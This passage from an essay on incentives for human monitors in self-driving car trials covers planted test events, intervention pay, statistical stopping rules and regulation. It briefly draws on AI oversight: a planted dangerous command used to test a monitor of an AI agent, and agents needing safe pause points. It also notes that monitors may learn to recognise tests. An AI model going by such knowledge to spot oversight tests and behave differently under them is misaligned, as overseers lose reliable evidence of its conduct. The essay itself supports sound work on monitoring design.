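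Reviewers will also overlook some missed interventions. If two of them search the same logs separately, the company can estimate how many they overlooked. Suppose one finds 12, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 12, or two-thirds, so her 10 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be about 15. Together they found 14, so they probably overlooked one. The method assumes that the reviewers overlook different cases, so if both tend to overlook slow drifts, the true number is higher.

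It helps if reviewers judge a situation before they see how it ended, because most missed interventions end harmlessly. They should not work for the team whose record they are reviewing, since how they classify interventions affects its missed rate. If Team B called all its precautionary interventions necessary, its missed rate would fall from 40% to 8/28, or 29%. A replay in which the car clears a pedestrian by an inch isn't enough to show that an intervention was unnecessary. Reviewers could vary their assumptions about how the pedestrian moves, and call the intervention necessary if the car hits the pedestrian in any plausible version.

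Precautionary interventions should carry no penalty, because a good driver makes many of them. If she takes over whenever the chance of a collision reaches 1%, 99 out of 100 takeovers at that threshold will turn out to be unnecessary, and penalizing her for those would punish her for following the right policy.

The number of interventions is still worth recording, because a sudden rise may mean that a software update has made the car behave strangely, and a sudden fall may mean that drivers have started waiting longer to intervene.

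Companies can still discipline test drivers. Before the crash, Uber's written policy called for retraining after an avoidable error such as hitting a kerb, and dismissal for using a phone while operating a test car. Punishing phone use regardless of what happens on the road gives a driver no reason to delay a takeover.

### Planted test events

If a car needs help only once a month, the company will wait a long time to learn whether its drivers are paying attention. It can find out sooner by planting harmless test events. Airports do this with security screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

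The need for well-designed intervention rules and measures grows as the system improves. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue that a company has to consider how well people can supervise a system given how it fails and how often. Laboratory work supports their concern. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

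An event planted to test a monitor must be safe even if the monitor misses it. The dangerous command that Anthropic's vendor planted met this requirement because approving it had no effect. On a public road, the car could signal left when its route goes right, but it must not swerve towards anyone. More realistic faults should be staged on a closed track. Monitors should know that tests will happen but not when.

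If a team misses 5 of 50 planted events, its miss rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 22%. The company can compare this with the miss rate on real hazards. If drivers catch 90% of planted events but only 60% of real ones, the real ones may be harder to see, or drivers may see them and choose not to intervene. Interviews and video could help distinguish these explanations.

Planted events also interrupt runs, so the schedule should allow time for them. If there are too many, monitors could learn to look for tests instead of danger, and a monitor who suspects that every odd movement is a test may respond less urgently to a real danger. A company should vary the events and stop using any that monitors have learned to recognise.

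### Why paying for interventions fails

A bonus for each intervention is a poor fix for penalties that make monitors wait, because it rewards needless interventions. A driver who earns $5 per takeover makes the most money by taking over constantly, even on an empty road. Her needless takeovers would make the useful cases hard to find in the review queue, and some of her braking might cause a crash.

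Paying only for necessary interventions is worse, because it would reward the delay that the payment was supposed to prevent. A driver who brakes early may never be able to prove that there was any danger, whereas one who waits until the car is about to hit something has an obvious claim to the bonus.

A bonus for a low rate of missed interventions is less harmful, but it gives everyone who classifies or reports them a reason to call them something else. A fixed wage, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, is the safest choice. It doesn't motivate a lazy monitor, so the company still needs planted events and supervision.

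### Pausing the whole trial

A monitor who handles one dangerous event after another may not know that colleagues are doing the same, so the trial needs a stopping rule.

Suppose the company considers one serious event per 100,000 miles acceptable. If events are independent and happen at exactly that rate, the number in the first 100,000 miles follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. The chance of three or fewer is

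e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) ≈ 98.1%.

Four or more would therefore happen only about 2% of the time, so the fourth event should trigger a pause, even if the car hasn't finished the 100,000 miles. Checking after every event doesn't change the 2%, because the count can't go down after it reaches four.

Repeating the test increases the chance of a pause for an acceptable car. If the company starts a new count every 100,000 miles, such a car has a 17% chance of at least one pause in its first million miles.

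| True events per 100,000 miles | Chance of a pause in the first 100,000 miles | Chance of at least one pause in a million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 17% |
| 2 | 14% | 79% |
| 3 | 35% | 99% |
| 5 | 73% | Almost 100% |

Separate counts can miss a cluster of events that straddles two of them, such as two events just before the count restarts and two just after. A company can avoid this by always counting events over the most recent 100,000 miles, but this raises the chance of a false alarm over a million miles to about 37%.

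Raising the limit to five events per count would cut false alarms from 17% to about 4%. But a car three times as dangerous as it should be would then have only an 18% chance of triggering a pause in its first 100,000 miles, down from 35%. The lower limit seems better because a pause is easier to reverse than a decision to end a drug trial. People who run clinical trials also accept weaker evidence when they stop a trial for harm.

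The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) contains a rule that is much quicker to react. In its example, a hypothetical company has one minor collision in its first 309,000 driverless miles. That is a rate of 324 per 100 million miles, above the limit of 132, so the company goes on provisional status. But a company whose true collision rate was exactly at the limit would have at least one collision in that distance about a third of the time. The framework lets the regulator consider context, which softens the rule, but it would be better to allow for chance in the rule itself.

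If the company counts only collisions as serious events, drivers can hide how dangerous a car is by taking over before it crashes. If it counts every necessary takeover but not the ones drivers failed to make, a team that has already had three events has a reason not to take over in the next dangerous situation. The company should count each situation in which, as far as reviewers can tell, the car would have hit somebody without a takeover, whether or not the driver took over. It could also withhold the running total from drivers, much as a clinical trial withholds interim results from doctors.

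A group outside the test team should apply the intervention rule and decide when to restart testing. Some events, such as a serious injury, should pause testing the first time they happen.

### What existing rules say about incentives

Existing rules say much more about monitors' skills than about what intervening might cost them.

The EU AI Act exempts most testing that takes place before a system goes on the market, but Article 60 sets separate rules for tests in real conditions. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. It covers high-risk AI in areas such as hiring and education, and amendments the EU published in July extended it to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The main duties for finished high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August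 2028, depending on the type of system.

A company needs approval for its testing plan, but if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan is generally considered approved. Test subjects normally have to give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the company must fix the danger immediately or suspend the test until it has.

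The EU AI Act also requires overseers to have the "necessary capacity, training and authority". Authority is a good start, but Article 60 has no rule on how a company may pay or appraise overseers, and it doesn't protect them from detriment as it does test subjects. The article also limits a test to six months, which the company can extend once by another six months if it explains why it needs the time. The limit makes sense for the subjects, but it gives a company that hasn't scheduled time for interruptions another reason to resent them.

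A new Article 60a lets member states allow field tests of self-driving cars under national frameworks. These frameworks must include most of Article 60's conditions, including the one on overseers. They can leave out the requirement that the system's decisions be reversible, presumably because a collision can't be reversed. Since member states still have to write these frameworks, they could add a rule that overseers must not be worse off for stopping a test.

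The British code comes closer to addressing the problem by requiring a driver who is "willing" to take over. The 2023 version, which the Department for Transport has since revised, covers safety drivers' licences, training, hours and behaviour, and recommends a second driver where possible. It also recommends that companies consider how to measure a driver's performance but doesn't suggest a measure. A company that followed this advice by counting takeovers could make its drivers less willing to intervene.

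Companies that trial automated vehicles in Britain should also prepare a safety case. *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), from BSI, the national standards body, sets requirements for the safety case when a safety driver is in the vehicle. The safety case seems the natural place for a company to explain how it pays and appraises its drivers. Koopman and Osyk say a credible case has to show that the supervisor is alert and responds to failures in time. A company can't show that if its managers criticise drivers for responding early.

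The third set of rules is J3018, SAE International's guidance on road tests with a driver in the vehicle. In its published summary, SAE asks for accurate and consistent reports of unexpected behaviour, but doesn't mention pay or appraisal. The guidance doesn't cover closed-course testing, which is where late interventions should take place. SAE also recommends pairing new testers with experienced ones, who teach them how to react. This works only if the experienced testers have good habits, unlike the Tesla trainer who praised a near miss.

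Some companies have reason to fix their incentives without new rules, since a fatal crash can end a programme. But Koopman told Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that companies have significant incentives to cut corners at other road users' expense. A regulator could limit its document request to little more than the bonus scheme and the instructions on when to take over. Those documents wouldn't show what a supervisor says in the car, so the regulator would also need to interview drivers in private.

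### Can needless takeovers cause accidents?

A rule that encourages intervention could do more harm than good if intervening is itself dangerous. For example, a driver who brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind, and one who grabs the wheel may swerve into another lane.

The threshold model can include this risk. Suppose one needless takeover in 1,000 causes a rear-end collision, which does a fiftieth as much harm as hitting a cyclist. The driver should then take over only if the chance of hitting the cyclist is above 0.001 × 1/50, or 0.002%. This threshold is one-thousandth of the 2% at which the driver in the earlier example acted after her supervisor had criticised her. It would be higher if the takeover were as likely to cause a serious crash as a minor one, and it might be much higher on a fast, crowded motorway.

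Early takeovers are also usually gentler. In the example of the parked lorry, a driver who reacts 70 metres away can stop by braking at about 3 metres per second squared, less than half as hard as an emergency stop. The Oxfordshire operators intervened early to spare their passengers heavy braking.

Training can reduce the remaining danger. Drivers can practise checking their mirrors and braking gently when they are unsure about a hazard, and the British code treats practice in switching between automated and manual control as particularly important. AI agents similarly need safe stopping points. Halting an agent halfway through moving a database could leave the data in a worse state than finishing the move or never starting it, so its designers should let it pause between steps and undo the last one.

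### Would caution cost lives?

The more serious objection is that delay can kill people. More than 37,000 people died in American car crashes in 2017, many because of drivers' errors. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) explain that the argument for self-driving cars implies the benefits start as soon as somebody can show the cars are safer. If a technology would save 1,000 lives a year, each week of unnecessary delay means about 19 more deaths.

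Suppose that drivers who feel free to intervene interrupt 15% of runs, and that pressure to wait would reduce this to 10%. To get 1,000 complete runs, the company would need 1,177 starts without that pressure instead of 1,112 with it, or about 6% more. This would add three weeks to a year-long trial with the same cars. The delay would lead to almost 60 deaths, probably more than late interventions would have caused during the trial.

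But the company can avoid the three-week delay. If it has 100 test cars, it can finish on time by adding six more, with drivers. The expense is small for a company about to launch a product that would save 1,000 lives a year.

The benefit also depends on the car being as safe as the company believes. Drivers who hold back make that harder to know, because their record mixes the car's skill with luck. An accident can cause a longer delay than caution would. Uber kept its cars off public roads for nine months after Elaine Herzberg's death, and California revoked the driverless permits of its competitor Cruise in 2023 after one of its cars hit and dragged a pedestrian. (Nobody was monitoring from inside that car, so the case shows only what an accident can cost a company.)

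The objection is stronger against the stopping rule, because adding cars can't make up for a pause that grounds the whole fleet. An acceptable car has a 17% chance of at least one false alarm in a million miles. If that leads to a two-week pause, the average delay is about 2.4 days, or between six and seven lives at 1,000 a year. The rule is worth this delay only if there is a fair chance that the car is more dangerous than the company thinks. That is likely early in a trial and less likely after several million good miles, so the company could reasonably relax the limit as evidence accumulates. It should set the terms for relaxing the limit before the trial starts, when nobody has a pause to avoid.
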